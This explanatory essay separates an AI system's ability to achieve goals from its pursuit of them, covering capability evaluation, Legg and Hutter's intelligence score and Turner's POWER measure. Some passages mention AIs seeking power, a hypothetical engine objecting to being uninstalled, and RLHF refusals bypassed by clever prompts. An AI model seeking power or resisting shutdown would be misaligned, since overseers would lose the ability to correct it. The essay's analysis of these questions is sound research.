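# Being able to achieve any goal and actually pursuing one

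## Being able to achieve goals and having a goal

Some writers on artificial intelligence define intelligence as an ability to achieve goals, others measure power by how many goals an agent could reach, and some legal texts define an AI system partly by its objectives. The claim that "this system can achieve almost any goal" underlies many of these statements and has two readings. On the **ability reading**, the system would achieve a goal if someone gave it that goal or if it tried for it. On the **pursuit reading**, the system has a goal and chooses its actions because they serve that goal.

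A chess engine, a program that calculates chess moves, can achieve far fewer goals than "almost any", but it clearly shows the difference between being able to achieve a goal and pursuing one. Most engines rely on a separate program to draw the board, and the two exchange text commands under a shared protocol. *Description of the universal chess interface (UCI)* (Meyer-Kahlen, 2004) specifies that the engine should start up and wait for input. The other program then sends a position and a command to search, and the engine returns a move.

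Suppose someone leaves a strong engine running overnight on a laptop without setting up a game. "This engine can beat any human player" is true on the ability reading but false on the pursuit reading, because the engine isn't looking for an opponent or trying to beat anyone. The reverse case is a beginner who plays every evening and always loses, since they try to win but have very little ability.

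The difference matters in arguments about AI risk. *Distilled—AGI Safety from First Principles*, a summary of an argument by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, lists as separate premises that people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans and that those AIs will be autonomous agents pursuing large-scale goals. Someone could accept the premise about intelligence and still want a reason to believe the one about goals.

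### The ability reading

The best-known philosophical account of "can", the conditional analysis, closely fits the ability reading. It holds that a person has the ability to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) quotes a 1748 passage in which David Hume came near this view, describing liberty as the power to act or not as one's will decides. Since the analysis concerns what would happen, a swimmer keeps the ability to swim while asleep on dry land, and an engine keeps its strength while nobody is playing.

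Philosophers also separate general from specific ability. In the Encyclopedia's example, a trained tennis player who is miles from any court and has no racquet still has the general ability to serve. When she is on the service line with a ball and a racquet, she has the specific ability as well, because nothing prevents her from serving. The idle engine is like the player without a racquet. People who make claims about AI systems often don't specify which kind of ability they mean, and the difference can matter a good deal. For example, a model that can book flights when it has a web browser lacks the specific ability to do so in a chat window without one.

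The standard objection to the conditional analysis is that S may be unable to try. In 1968, Keith Lehrer imagined himself with a pathological aversion to small red sugar balls, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. Someone offers him a bowl of them. His arm works and the bowl is within reach, so the conditional is true: if he chose to take one, he would. But he cannot bring himself to choose to, so he is unable to take one. In 2017, Matthew Mandelkern and co-authors proposed a repair, on which S can do A if some action is practically available to S such that, if S tried it, S would do A. This gives the right answer about the candy only if we already know that choosing it is not available to Lehrer, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the repair doesn't explain what makes an action available.

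An agent can also fail at something she is able to do. A good golfer who misses an easy putt, for example, presumably had the ability to make it. One natural response is to judge ability by success across many attempts, as evaluators of AI systems already do.

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapted the conditional analysis to machine-learning models. Their rough version is that a model has a capability to do X just when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried" (their quotation marks). The exact version replaces trying with something an evaluator can check. A model is able to do X if there are background conditions, such as a style of prompt and a way of sampling the model's output, under which the following holds reliably across test questions: if the best explanation of the output is that it is directed at doing X, then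 the model succeeds at X.

Arithmetic shows why the clause about explanation is needed. A language model asked for 23 + 34 may return 57. If it was first told to answer 57 to every question, it will also return 57, but without adding the numbers. An evaluator can tell the two cases apart by changing the question. If 23 becomes 24, a model that is adding changes its answer, while a model told to answer 57 does not. If only the wording changes, to "the sum of 23 and 34", a model that is adding keeps its answer. An output counts as an attempt at X when it changes with the parts of the input that matter to X and stays the same when only the other parts change.

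Harding and Sharadin acknowledge several limits of this test. It cannot distinguish between two tasks that would produce the same behaviour in every situation. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input is relevant. Researchers can never determine the best explanation from behaviour alone, so in hard cases they may have to look at the computation inside the model.

The resulting procedure is to collect many outputs, discard those that do not count as attempts, and measure how often the rest succeed. Suppose an evaluator asks a model for 100 phishing emails, and the model refuses 90 times, writes a convincing email 9 times and botches one. The overall success rate is 9%, but the success rate among attempts is 90%, which is the figure to use when the question is what the model is able to do. Harding and Sharadin would want more than ten attempts before trusting that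 figure, because they warn against basing capability claims on a narrow range of tries. They also recommend that evaluators measure and report how often the model attempts the task, here 10%, when the concern is what it will actually do.

They use the same split to explain the effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on human ratings of its answers. The training makes harmful attempts much rarer. It seems to have little effect on what happens when the model does make one, since it changes the model relatively little, further training easily reverses it, and cleverly written prompts get around it.

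If the training worked perfectly, no prompt could get the model to make an attempt. As in Lehrer's candy example, "If it tried, it would succeed" might still be true, yet most people would want to call the model unable. Harding and Sharadin accept that this is a problem and offer Mandelkern's repair as one way to solve it, but they are unsure whether the conditional has a definite truth value in such a case. Their uncertainty seems appropriate, and the case is hypothetical for present systems anyway.

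This account defines ability in terms of trying, but it implies very little pursuit of goals because the trying is limited to a single output. The prompt supplies the task, and the task ends when the model answers. A model can pass every capability test in this way without having any goal that lasts beyond one question. Harding and Sharadin deliberately take no position on whether models are agents.

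### The pursuit reading

Evidence for pursuit has to come from how a system selects its actions. Three marks are useful.

- The system chooses actions for their effect on an outcome. If an action stopped leading to the outcome, the system would stop choosing it.
- It adjusts when something blocks it, and looks for another route to the same outcome.
- It persists. After a failure or an interruption it takes the matter up again.

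A woman walking to a railway station who learns that the trains now leave from a different station goes there instead. If the road is closed, she takes another, and if a friend stops her to talk, she sets off again afterwards. A wind-up toy car pointed at the same station might also get there, but it would roll in that direction wherever the trains left from, and if it hit a kerb, it would push against it until the spring ran down.

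No mark is enough by itself. A river adjusts and persists in a sense, since it flows around a boulder and keeps going for thousands of years, but it does not compare courses by where they lead. A program might compare thousands of possible actions by their consequences, print the best one and halt, which shows the first mark without the other two. All three also come in degrees, which is why researchers speak of goal-directedness, the degree to which a system uses its abilities to bring about a goal, and have designed tests for it.

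Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, gives a longer list of traits: self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility. Consequentialism, which here means judging plans by the value of their outcomes, corresponds to the first mark, and flexibility corresponds to the second. Coherence, which means that the whole system works towards the plan it judges best, is close to persistence. The three marks leave out scale, which is how far away and how far into the future a system considers effects. A system could show all three marks strongly even if its goal concerned only the next ten seconds.

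Ngo also distinguishes a system's design objectives, which are the goals its designers or evolution selected it to do well at, from the goals the system itself wants to achieve. Insects sustain complicated societies through evolved instincts that don't require an ant to understand what the colony is for. Ngo thinks game-playing programs such as AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, are probably also good at achieving their objective without understanding what it is. If he is right, even spectacular success at a goal does not settle whether a system is pursuing it.

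### Agents, rewards and goals

Much of the vocabulary in this area comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from numerical rewards. In this field, an **agent** is anything that receives observations and sends back actions. This can confuse newcomers, because in ordinary English and in philosophy an agent is someone who acts for reasons. The **environment** is whatever the agent interacts with. It receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. For a chess engine, the environment is the board, the rules and the opponent.

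A **reward function** is a rule that assigns a number to each situation, and people use it to state an objective. A **policy** is a rule that says what a system does in each situation, and an optimal policy is one that collects the most expected reward for a given reward function. Changing the reward function can therefore change which policy is optimal. Suppose a win in a game is worth 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Move A leads to a win 60% of the time, a draw 30% and a loss 10%, so its expected reward is 0.60 + 0.15 = 0.75. Move B wins 70% of the time and loses 30%, which gives 0.70, so the optimal policy plays A. If the player must win this game to take the tournament, a draw is worth nothing. The position and the odds are the same, but A's expected reward falls to 0.60 while B's stays at 0.70, so the optimal policy plays B.

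These definitions do not require the reward function to be inside the system. An analyst can write one down and use it to score any policy, including a printed table of moves that a clerk looks up. Universal intelligence, Legg and Hutter's score of a system across all computable environments, also takes its rewards from outside the system. So calling a policy optimal for a reward function means that it does as well as possible by someone's standard, whether or not the system cares about that standard.

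A **final goal** is something a system seeks for its own sake, and an **instrumental goal** is something it seeks as a means to another goal. A chess player who wants to win tries to capture her opponent's queen because that helps her win, and she willingly gives up her own queen if that forces checkmate. *AGI safety from first principles* applies the distinction to the worry that AIs might gain too much power over people. They might seek power as a means to other goals, seek it for its own sake, or gain it without pursuing it, for instance because humans gave it to them.

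### Three ways a goal can be present

To say that a system "has a goal" is still vague, because a goal can be present in quite different ways.

A goal is **built in** when design, training or evolution has shaped the system's behaviour to serve it. A thermostat's built-in goal is to hold a set temperature, and an ant's is to serve its colony. A chess engine's code scores positions by how good they are for the side to move. A built-in goal may be active only some of the time. The engine's scoring code, for example, does not run until a search begins.

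A goal is **supplied with a task** when a user's request sets it, such as finding the best move in a game or translating a letter. The goal normally ends when the task is done. That can take a second or a week, and the system may pursue the goal very persistently until then.

A **standing goal** persists between tasks and concerns the future. For example, a game-playing engine with the goal of holding the highest rating in the world would have reasons to act between games. It might look for opponents who would raise its rating, avoid those who might lower it, and, if it were clever enough, object to being uninstalled.

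The categories overlap, since "built in" and "supplied with a task" describe where a goal comes from and "standing" describes how long it lasts. A user can supply a standing goal ("from now on, keep this account above a thousand pounds"), and a designer can build one in. *Bounded Alignment* (2025), a position paper on artificial general intelligence, describes a paradox present since the start of AI over whether the aim is to provide tools for achieving human goals or to create autonomous entities with their own motivations and goals. According to the paper, most work has assumed the aim is tools, from Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics to present-day safety research. A tool needs only the goals its users supply, while an autonomous entity with its own motivations would presumably have standing ones.

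### Questions to ask of a claim about goals

When someone says that a system achieves goals, a reader can ask who supplies the goal, when it ends, and what the system would do without it.

A report might claim that an AI agent "achieves complex software goals over many hours". If the tester wrote the goal into the prompt and the run stops when the code passes its checks, this is evidence that the agent can achieve such goals and that it pursues them for as long as the task lasts. It is not evidence that the agent wants software to exist. If the agent kept changing the code after the tester had accepted it and closed the task, the tester would have reason to look for a standing goal.

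The hardest question is often what the system would do without the goal. If the goal is supplied from outside, an observer can withhold the task and watch what the system does. A chess engine, for example, waits. But no one can remove a built-in goal without altering the system. A chess engine stripped of its position scores may still produce legal moves, but it is a different and much worse engine, and its behaviour shows little about what goal the original was pursuing. The observer instead has to change the circumstances, such as by blocking the usual route to the outcome or offering an easier one, and see whether the system adapts to reach the outcome or behaves as before.

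## How to read the Legg–Hutter intelligence score

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply to people, dogs, flies and chatbots. They collected definitions by psychologists and summarized what these had in common in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula that gives any system a score, which they call its universal intelligence.

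The informal definition is about ability, but the formula adds up the reward that a system collects through its actions across many environments. A system that could collect the reward but doesn't pursue it gets a low score, just like a system that is bad at everything.

### The formula, term by term

In the formula, Υ (upsilon) is the score, π is the agent and μ is an environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

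The sign Σ means that you work out the expression after it for every environment in a large set and add up the results.

The agent π is a policy that gives the probability of each possible next action, based on everything that has happened so far. Legg and Hutter allow anything to produce the actions, including a learning program, a person pushing buttons on a keyboard, or an algorithm that only prints the digits of the square root of *e*. So the score depends on what the agent does in each situation, not on how or why the agent chooses it.

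The environment μ specifies how likely each next observation and reward is, given the history so far. Legg and Hutter's example is a game in which two 50-cent coins are tossed each round. The player guesses how many heads will come up and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds on average. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player notices after a while and changes the guess. The sum includes every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, provided the rewards meet one condition.

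The term V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent π can expect to collect in the environment μ. This total depends on how early rewards are weighed against late ones. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 a round, while another spends 80 rounds exploring at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 every round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to 900. The usual solution is to shrink each reward by a fixed percentage for every round of delay. Legg and Hutter rejected this because at 5% a round the agent hardly looks more than 20 rounds ahead, and for any such limit there is a task that needs a longer view. They instead require that each reward lies between 0 and 1 and that no environment gives more than 1 in total. An environment that runs forever must therefore give less and less reward as time goes on, so the preference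 for early or late reward is part of the environment.

K(μ) is the complexity of the environment μ, which Legg and Hutter measure by the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, whereas no short program can print a random string of the same length. The length depends on the programming language, which theorists fix by choosing a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.

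The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so an environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one whose shortest program is 20 bits long gets about a millionth. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to favour agents that prefer simple explanations. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers but continues with 58. An intelligent person chooses the simpler rule, which is usually the better choice when simple environments carry more weight.

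The sum favors agents that do well in many environments. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, gets a very low score because chess is one complex environment with a tiny weight and Deep Blue can't do anything else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple program that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined a few years earlier, gets the highest score. It considers every computable environment that fits its history, gives the simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. No program can calculate K in general, so nobody can build AIXI or calculate an exact score for a real system. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating a system's score by testing it on a large sample of randomly generated environments.

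### Where the goal comes in

The formula has no separate term for goals. Legg and Hutter grant that an agent "could be intelligent, in an abstract sense, without having any objective", or might have no desire to use its intelligence on the world around it. They set such agents aside because, they argue, the intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequences. They want to measure the kind of intelligence that "comes into effect when the agent has an objective that it actively pursues".

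This argument applies only to an agent that never acts under any conditions, which would give an observer no evidence of its ability. A chess engine sits idle until it receives a position, but an observer can test its strength by sending it positions.

Legg and Hutter need a way for the agent to know its goal. Building the goal in would limit each agent to one, and explaining it in words fails even with animals as clever as dogs and cats. They instead use reward, as animal trainers do. The environment sends the agent a number that indicates how good its situation is, and the agent's goal is to get as much of this reward as possible. In a narrow sense every agent then has the same fixed goal, as a dog might always be after treats, but in a broader sense the goal can be anything, because the environment can give reward for winning a game, solving a puzzle or doing a trick.

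The score works well for an agent that seeks reward. Legg and Hutter can represent any goal by an environment that rewards achieving it, and the agent's total reward across those environments shows how good it is at achieving goals. But this assumes that the agent seeks reward, and the formula doesn't test that assumption, because π can be any policy. A policy that isn't directed at reward still gets a score, usually a low one.

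Legg and Hutter treat placing an agent in an environment that rewards something as giving it a goal, and they score the agent by the reward it collects. But a system that doesn't care about the reward hasn't been given a goal. A high score is still good evidence of ability, since the system would in fact collect the reward. A low score could mean that the system is incapable, that it is pursuing something else, or that it isn't pursuing anything. A low success rate at writing phishing emails is ambiguous in the same way when the model refuses most of the requests.

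A high score doesn't show much about what goes on inside the system. Legg and Hutter discuss the philosopher Ned Block's objection that a gigantic look-up table of ready-made answers could appear intelligent, and reply that they don't care, because a table that performs well across a huge range of environments has the powerful property they want to measure. That is reasonable for a measure of performance, but finding out whether a system has reward as its goal, or merely behaves as though it did, requires other evidence.

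In a reply to critics near the end of their paper, Legg and Hutter admit that having the environment supply the rewards is a simplification. Strictly speaking, a reward is an interpretation of what is going on, not something that exists in the universe by itself. In humans this interpretation happens internally, as with the pain of touching something hot. But an agent with complete control over its own rewards could give itself the maximum all the time, which they compare to taking drugs. They write that it would be "more accurate" to have an agent, an environment and a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent, but for convenience they make the goal system part of the environment.

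### Ten rounds with two buttons

Suppose there are only two environments, L and R, each with a weight of one half. In both, the agent faces a left button and a right button for ten rounds. In L, the left button gives a reward of +1 and the right button gives −1. In R, the rewards are reversed. Pressing nothing gives 0 in either environment. Nobody tells the agent which environment it is in. The score is the average reward per round across the two environments.

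In Legg and Hutter's version, rewards never fall below 0, so the example uses the version in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021), where environments can punish agents as well as reward them.

| Agent | Total in L | Total in R | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries left, then keeps to whichever button pays | +10 | +8 | 0.9 |
| Tries left, then keeps to whichever button costs | −8 | −10 | −0.9 |
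| Always presses left | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| Presses left and right in turn | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Waits for an instruction | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first agent seeks reward. In L its first press gains a point, so it stays with the left button and scores 10. In R its first press loses a point, so it switches and gains 9 over the other nine rounds, for a total of 8. Its average across L and R is 9 points over ten rounds, or 0.9 a round. The second agent seeks punishment with the same skill. In L it gains a point by accident on the first press and then loses nine, and in R it loses a point every time.

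Three very different agents score 0. One always presses left, whatever happens, and would continue even if the button gave it an electric shock. Another alternates between left and right. It might be equally mindless, or it might be trying to make a neat pattern and succeeding perfectly.

The last agent could be a language model connected to the buttons and then left alone. If an operator types "earn as much as you can", it plays like the first agent and scores 0.9. If the operator types "lose as much as you can", it scores −0.9. It could also make the pattern if asked. On the ability reading, it can achieve at least three goals in this game, while the reward-seeker, which only chases payments, achieves one, yet the formula gives the reward-seeker a far higher score.

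### Mirror-image agents

The punishment-seeker is an example of a mirror-image agent. Alexander and Hutter define an agent's mirror image, which they call its dual, as the agent that does what the original would do if every reward were a punishment and every punishment a reward. Environments also have mirror images, in which every reward changes sign. L and R are mirror images of each other.

An agent and its mirror image have exactly opposite Legg–Hutter scores, provided that the reference machine assigns each environment the same complexity as its mirror image. When a mirror-image agent plays in a mirror-image environment, everything happens as in the original game except that the rewards have the opposite sign, so the total reward is the negative of the original total. The sum that defines the score includes every environment's mirror image with the same weight, so the mirror-image agent's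 score is the negative of the original agent's.

Alexander and Hutter show how to make a symmetric machine of this kind from almost any reference machine. In the new machine, every program for an environment has to begin with one of two keywords, which specifies whether positive numbers in that program count as rewards or punishments. They argue that this removes a bias, because treating positive numbers as good is only a convention.

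It also follows that an agent that ignores rewards scores 0. Such an agent behaves the same way whatever the rewards' signs, so it is its own mirror image, and its score must equal its own negative. For example, the agent that always presses left scores 0 because any good luck it has in one environment is cancelled by equal bad luck in the mirror-image environment.

The result also covers systems much more impressive than a stuck button. A system that carries out written instructions flawlessly but ignores the reward signal also scores exactly 0. In the formal framework an instruction is an observation, so one environment in the sum displays the words "press left" and rewards the agent for obeying. A mirror-image environment displays the same words and penalizes the agent equally for obeying. The system presses left in both, so the reward and penalty cancel, and the same happens with every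 other instruction it might follow.

An instruction to earn as much reward as possible is an exception, because a system that follows it has to pay attention to rewards and will then do well in both an environment and its mirror image. Environments that contain this instruction raise the system's score only very slightly. If spelling out the instruction adds 30 bits to the shortest program for an environment, it cuts that environment's weight by a factor of about a billion.

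Alexander and Hutter consider taking the absolute value of the score, so that −0.9 counts as 0.9. If mathematical functions could have desires, they write, one might give a low scorer the benefit of the doubt and assume that it wanted punishment. They compare it to someone who gets every question wrong on a true-or-false intelligence test, which is as hard as getting every question right, so the person presumably knew the answers. They add that the absolute value would fit better with the orthogonality thesis, Nick Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. They regard the two measures as equally valid. The plain score measures performance, and the absolute value measures how consistently an agent can push rewards to an extreme in either direction.

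The absolute value corrects the punishment-seeker's score, but it only helps with the exact opposite of the goal the formula assumes. The pattern-maker and the waiting system still get 0. It also fails for an agent Alexander and Hutter describe, which flips a coin at the start of each game and then plays the whole game either as a given agent or as that agent's mirror image. If the given agent is the reward-seeker from the example, the coin-flipper averages 0.9 in half its games and −0.9 in the rest, so its score and the absolute value are both 0, although an observer who watched any single game to the end would see a skilled player.

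Knowing that an agent's score is negative would also be useful, since its owner could reverse the sign of its rewards and benefit from its skill. But Alexander and Hutter show that for some symmetric reference machines, no program can work out from an agent's definition whether its score is above or below 0. They leave open whether any symmetric machine avoids this problem.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, had already made the same point about the extremes of the scale. They keep rewards between 0 and 1 and replace each reward r with 1 − r to turn an agent that maximises reward into one that minimises it. Doing this to AIXI produces what they call its "twin sister", which works just as AIXI does but aims for as little reward as possible. AIXI has the highest possible score and the twin has the lowest, and Leike and Hutter point out that a very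 low score is as hard to get as a very high one. On their scale, it is natural to choose the weights so that an agent acting at random scores one half. The two-button scores follow the same pattern if the payments run from 0 to 1 instead of −1 to +1. The reward-seeker gets 0.95, the punishment-seeker gets 0.05, and the other three get one half each.

Readers should compare a universal intelligence score with the score of an agent that acts at random. Scoring far above or far below that agent takes skill, but an agent with any amount of skill can score near it.

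### How the weights affect the score

All of this assumes that the weights are sensible, and the choice of reference machine can make them very strange. In the two-button game, suppose that R had a weight of 0.95 and L a weight of 0.05. An agent that always pressed right, whatever happened, would score 0.90, while the reward-seeker would score 0.81 because it wastes its first press in R.

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved that under the full formula, an agent's universal intelligence can depend almost entirely on how it does in a single environment. For any environment, he constructs a reference machine on which the program for that environment is one bit long, which gives it a weight of one half. Programs for all the other environments have to start with a long string of zeros, so their combined weight is as small as he wants.

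Giving every environment the same weight doesn't solve the problem. Hibbard also proved that if all environments of a given size count equally, and each is finite and never returns to an earlier state, then every agent gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. The past holds no information about the future in such a collection, so no way of acting is better than any other. It is like a game in which a coin toss before each round decides which button gives the reward. For the score to separate good agents from bad ones, the weights have to favour environments with regularities that an agent can learn.

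Leike and Hutter showed that the choice of machine can reverse the ranking. AIXI scores highest if the score uses the machine that AIXI was defined with. On another machine, nearly all the weight can fall on an environment that gives no reward forever after AIXI's first move and the maximum reward forever after any other. AIXI then scores close to 0, and an agent that makes a different first move scores close to 1. For any policy that a computer can carry out, even "do nothing", there is a machine on which that policy scores almost as high as possible. Leike and Hutter conclude that universal intelligence is entirely subjective.

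Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of machine could change how agents rank, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. The machines in these proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but no one has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Alexander and Hutter offer their symmetry condition as a partial answer. It rules out the result about doing nothing, since an agent that never reacts to rewards scores 0 on every symmetric machine, but it doesn't rule out a machine that puts nearly all the weight on one environment and its mirror image. Alexander and Hutter also see an advantage in the score's dependence on the machine, because someone who wanted to measure chess intelligence could choose a machine on which chess-like environments have the shortest programs.

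The waiting system's score depends partly on the choice of reference machine, which sets the weight of each environment. The system scores about 0 with symmetric weights and could score near the top with weights that favour inaction. Neither score is a good measure of what the system could achieve if someone gave it a goal.

### Other definitions of intelligence

Several well-known definitions are worded like Legg and Hutter's but differ in how they describe the goal. Computer scientist John McCarthy called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", which fits the ability reading and doesn't specify whose goals they are. Artificial general intelligence researcher Ben Goertzel proposed "Achieving complex goals in complex environments" in 2006. *The Start Button Problem* (Calderonio, 2025) quotes his longer 2014 version, which specifies that the goals,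 tasks and environments should all be varied.

Goertzel's wording lists goals and environments separately, so a tester can change one and keep the other. The two-button game then becomes several tests, because the tester can ask for as much money as possible, as little as possible, or a left-right pattern, each in L and in R. The waiting system does well on all of these tests, while the reward-seeker does well only when asked for as much money as possible. A score that followed Goertzel's wording could therefore rank the waiting system above the reward-seeker. It would still need rules for choosing the goals and telling the system about them, which the short definition doesn't provide.

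Legg and Hutter could correctly reply that their set of environments already includes some that reward losing money on the buttons or making patterns. For an agent that always seeks reward, the two approaches may well give the same results. They also mention that Goertzel expected an AI system he was developing to do arbitrarily well on the ranking from which they derived universal intelligence, so he presumably didn't see a deep conflict. The results differ for systems that get their goals from something other than a reward signal.

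Hassan Masum and co-authors define intelligence empirically as "doing well at a broad range of tasks", without mentioning goals. They suggest comparing AI systems in pairs, much as chess organisations rate players. This suits systems that wait for instructions, because each task comes with its own request. Legg and Hutter object that the proposal doesn't settle which tasks to include or how much each should count. Under a definition based on task performance, a refusal also looks the same as an inability unless the tester records attempts separately.

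Some definitions do require the system to have goals of its own. The psychologist Robert Sternberg defines intelligence as skill in achieving "whatever it is you want to attain in your life" within one's social and cultural setting, so an aspiring basketball player and someone who wants good grades would each be measured against their own aims. The engineer James Albus counts success as achieving subgoals that support "the system's ultimate goal". A 2022 definition by Andrea Roli and co-authors is even more demanding, requiring a truly general AI to identify and refine its goals without human intervention. The waiting system doesn't choose its own goals, so it would not meet Roli's definition however many tasks it could do. It also has no ultimate goal between tasks, so Albus could count its successes only while it was working on one.

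Calderonio sees two properties running through definitions of general intelligence: generality, the ability to serve many purposes, and agency, the ability to act on an environment. He thinks that talk of achieving a variety of goals implies some form of agency, and he questions whether machines have it by asking whether they will act before somebody presses the start button. He describes an automated factory that builds cars without human help, but only after a person has started the production cycle. This shows that a very capable system may do nothing until someone starts it, but the system could still have a goal once it is running. In a second version, the robots find that a part is missing and redesign the car to get around the problem, which looks a lot like adjusting to reach an outcome. Calderonio maintains that they are only executing a program that made them adaptable. But a designer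 can also program a goal into a system, so the source of the robots' adaptability doesn't settle whether they have a goal.

Tests on people can also fail if we assume that everyone wants the reward. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six candidate definitions, one of which is maximising reward, using the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's criteria for replacing a vague concept with a precise one. Chen recalls the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which children could have more marshmallows if they waited, and points out that the test doesn't work for a child who doesn't like marshmallows. Likewise, a person playing a puzzle game against an AI may sacrifice points to have more fun, while the AI's designers probably built it to get the highest score. According to Chen, the comparison becomes fair if we assume that all the subjects, human or artificial, will pursue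 the reward, as Legg and Hutter did in 2007.

Chen also objects that a definition based on external reward overvalues greedy agents, which take whatever reward is available at each stage. This is a fair criticism of a test that scores each step separately, but it doesn't apply to universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter give the example of a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward each round, while climbing gives none and sliding down in the next round gives a much larger one. Over two rounds, an agent that climbs and slides receives about five times as much reward as one that rests, so the agent that plans ahead scores higher.

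Chen's own proposal, the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, is that intelligence combines the ability to predict the future accurately with the ability to benefit from those predictions. A system without goals, such as a weather model, could have the first ability. Testing for the second raises the old question again, because the tester has to decide what counts as a benefit for the system before measuring how much of it the system can get.

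## How to read power as average achievable value

A chess beginner who is a queen ahead could reach many outcomes that a grandmaster in a lost position could not. This kind of ability comes from the position rather than the player's skill, and in ordinary English it is closer to power than to intelligence.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) gave this idea a formula in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* and called their measure POWER. They started from a philosophical view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money is power in this sense because it helps with many goals, and a person in handcuffs has little power because handcuffs get in the way of most goals.

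### The formula and an example

The measure applies to an environment with a finite number of states, in which a system's actions take it from one state to another. The system collects a state's reward for every step it spends there. The POWER of a state s is:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

R is a reward function drawn at random from a distribution that the analyst chooses. V*(s) is the highest expected reward that any policy could collect from s onwards if R were the objective. The discount rate γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes delayed rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% of its value and a reward two steps away for 81%.

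The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the system is already in that state and its choices can't change that reward. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total reward into a reward per step. Without it, the totals would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

Suppose a robot stands between two doors. The left door opens onto a lobby with one room, and the right door opens onto a lobby with three rooms. The doors lock behind the robot, and once it enters a room it stays there. Each room gives a reward between 0 and 1 per step. Every value in that range is equally likely, and each room's reward is independent of the others. The lobbies and the starting point give no reward.

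Suppose the three rooms on the right have rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, and γ is 0.9. The best policy from the right lobby is to enter the room with reward 0.7. The weights of all the later steps add up to 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, so V* is 0.7 × 9 = 6.3. Multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 0.7, the reward of the best room.

The POWER of a lobby is therefore the reward of its best room, averaged over all reward functions. If you pick n numbers at random between 0 and 1, they cut the range into n + 1 gaps of equal average length, so the highest number is n/(n + 1) on average. The left lobby (n = 1) therefore has a POWER of 0.5, and the right lobby (n = 3) has 0.75.

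The right door is also optimal for three quarters of reward functions, since each of the four rooms is equally likely to be the best and three of them are on the right. This share doesn't always equal the right lobby's POWER. If the left lobby had two rooms, POWER would be 0.67 for the left lobby and 0.75 for the right, and the right door would be optimal for three fifths of reward functions.

Under Turner and colleagues' definition, one action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. At its starting point, the robot can still reach all four rooms, and its POWER is close to 0.8 if γ is near 1. It loses options whichever door it takes, but going right still counts as seeking power compared with going left.

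### Power belongs to a position

Any robot that can make the same moves has a POWER of 0.75 in the right lobby, including one that picks rooms at random and one that stands still until it gets a command. The formula uses the best policy for each reward function, but the robot doesn't need to be following any of them.

This is the main difference from universal intelligence, which adds up the reward that one policy collects across many environments.

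| | Universal intelligence | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Describes | a policy | a state in one environment |
| Stays fixed | the policy | the environment and the starting state |
| Varies | the environment and its rewards | the reward function |
| Behaviour that counts | whatever the policy does | the best possible policy for each reward function |

POWER depends on the state an agent is in rather than the agent's intelligence. Someone who inherits a fortune gains POWER without becoming more intelligent. In a locked room, AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest universal intelligence, would have a POWER of 0.5, and so would an inanimate object. A system that waits for instructions has about the same universal intelligence as an agent acting at random, but it has the same POWER as any other agent in the same state.

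A high POWER score doesn't imply that the system pursues anything, or even that it has the skill to use its position. Turner and colleagues discuss this problem in an appendix. Some policy has you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win.

One example is a fork with two end states on the left and three on the right. Two of the three on the right are like safes with extremely long combinations, because only one action out of an astronomically large number leads to each. With uniformly distributed rewards, the right side has a POWER of 0.75 and the left side has 0.67. But an agent that hasn't found the combinations can in practice reach only one end state on the right, worth 0.5 on average, so it is better off on the left.

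A second version of POWER covers such cases by replacing the best policy with the one the agent would actually use. It requires a function that takes any reward function and returns the agent's policy for it. This is very close to the ability reading, because the function describes what the agent would do if given each goal. It doesn't specify which goal, if any, the agent has.

### What the theorems prove

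POWER depends on the distribution of reward functions. If the analyst were certain that the left room gave a reward of 1 and the others gave 0, the left lobby would have a POWER of 1 and the right lobby a POWER of 0. Turner and colleagues address this dependence by considering every way of rearranging the rewards among the states.

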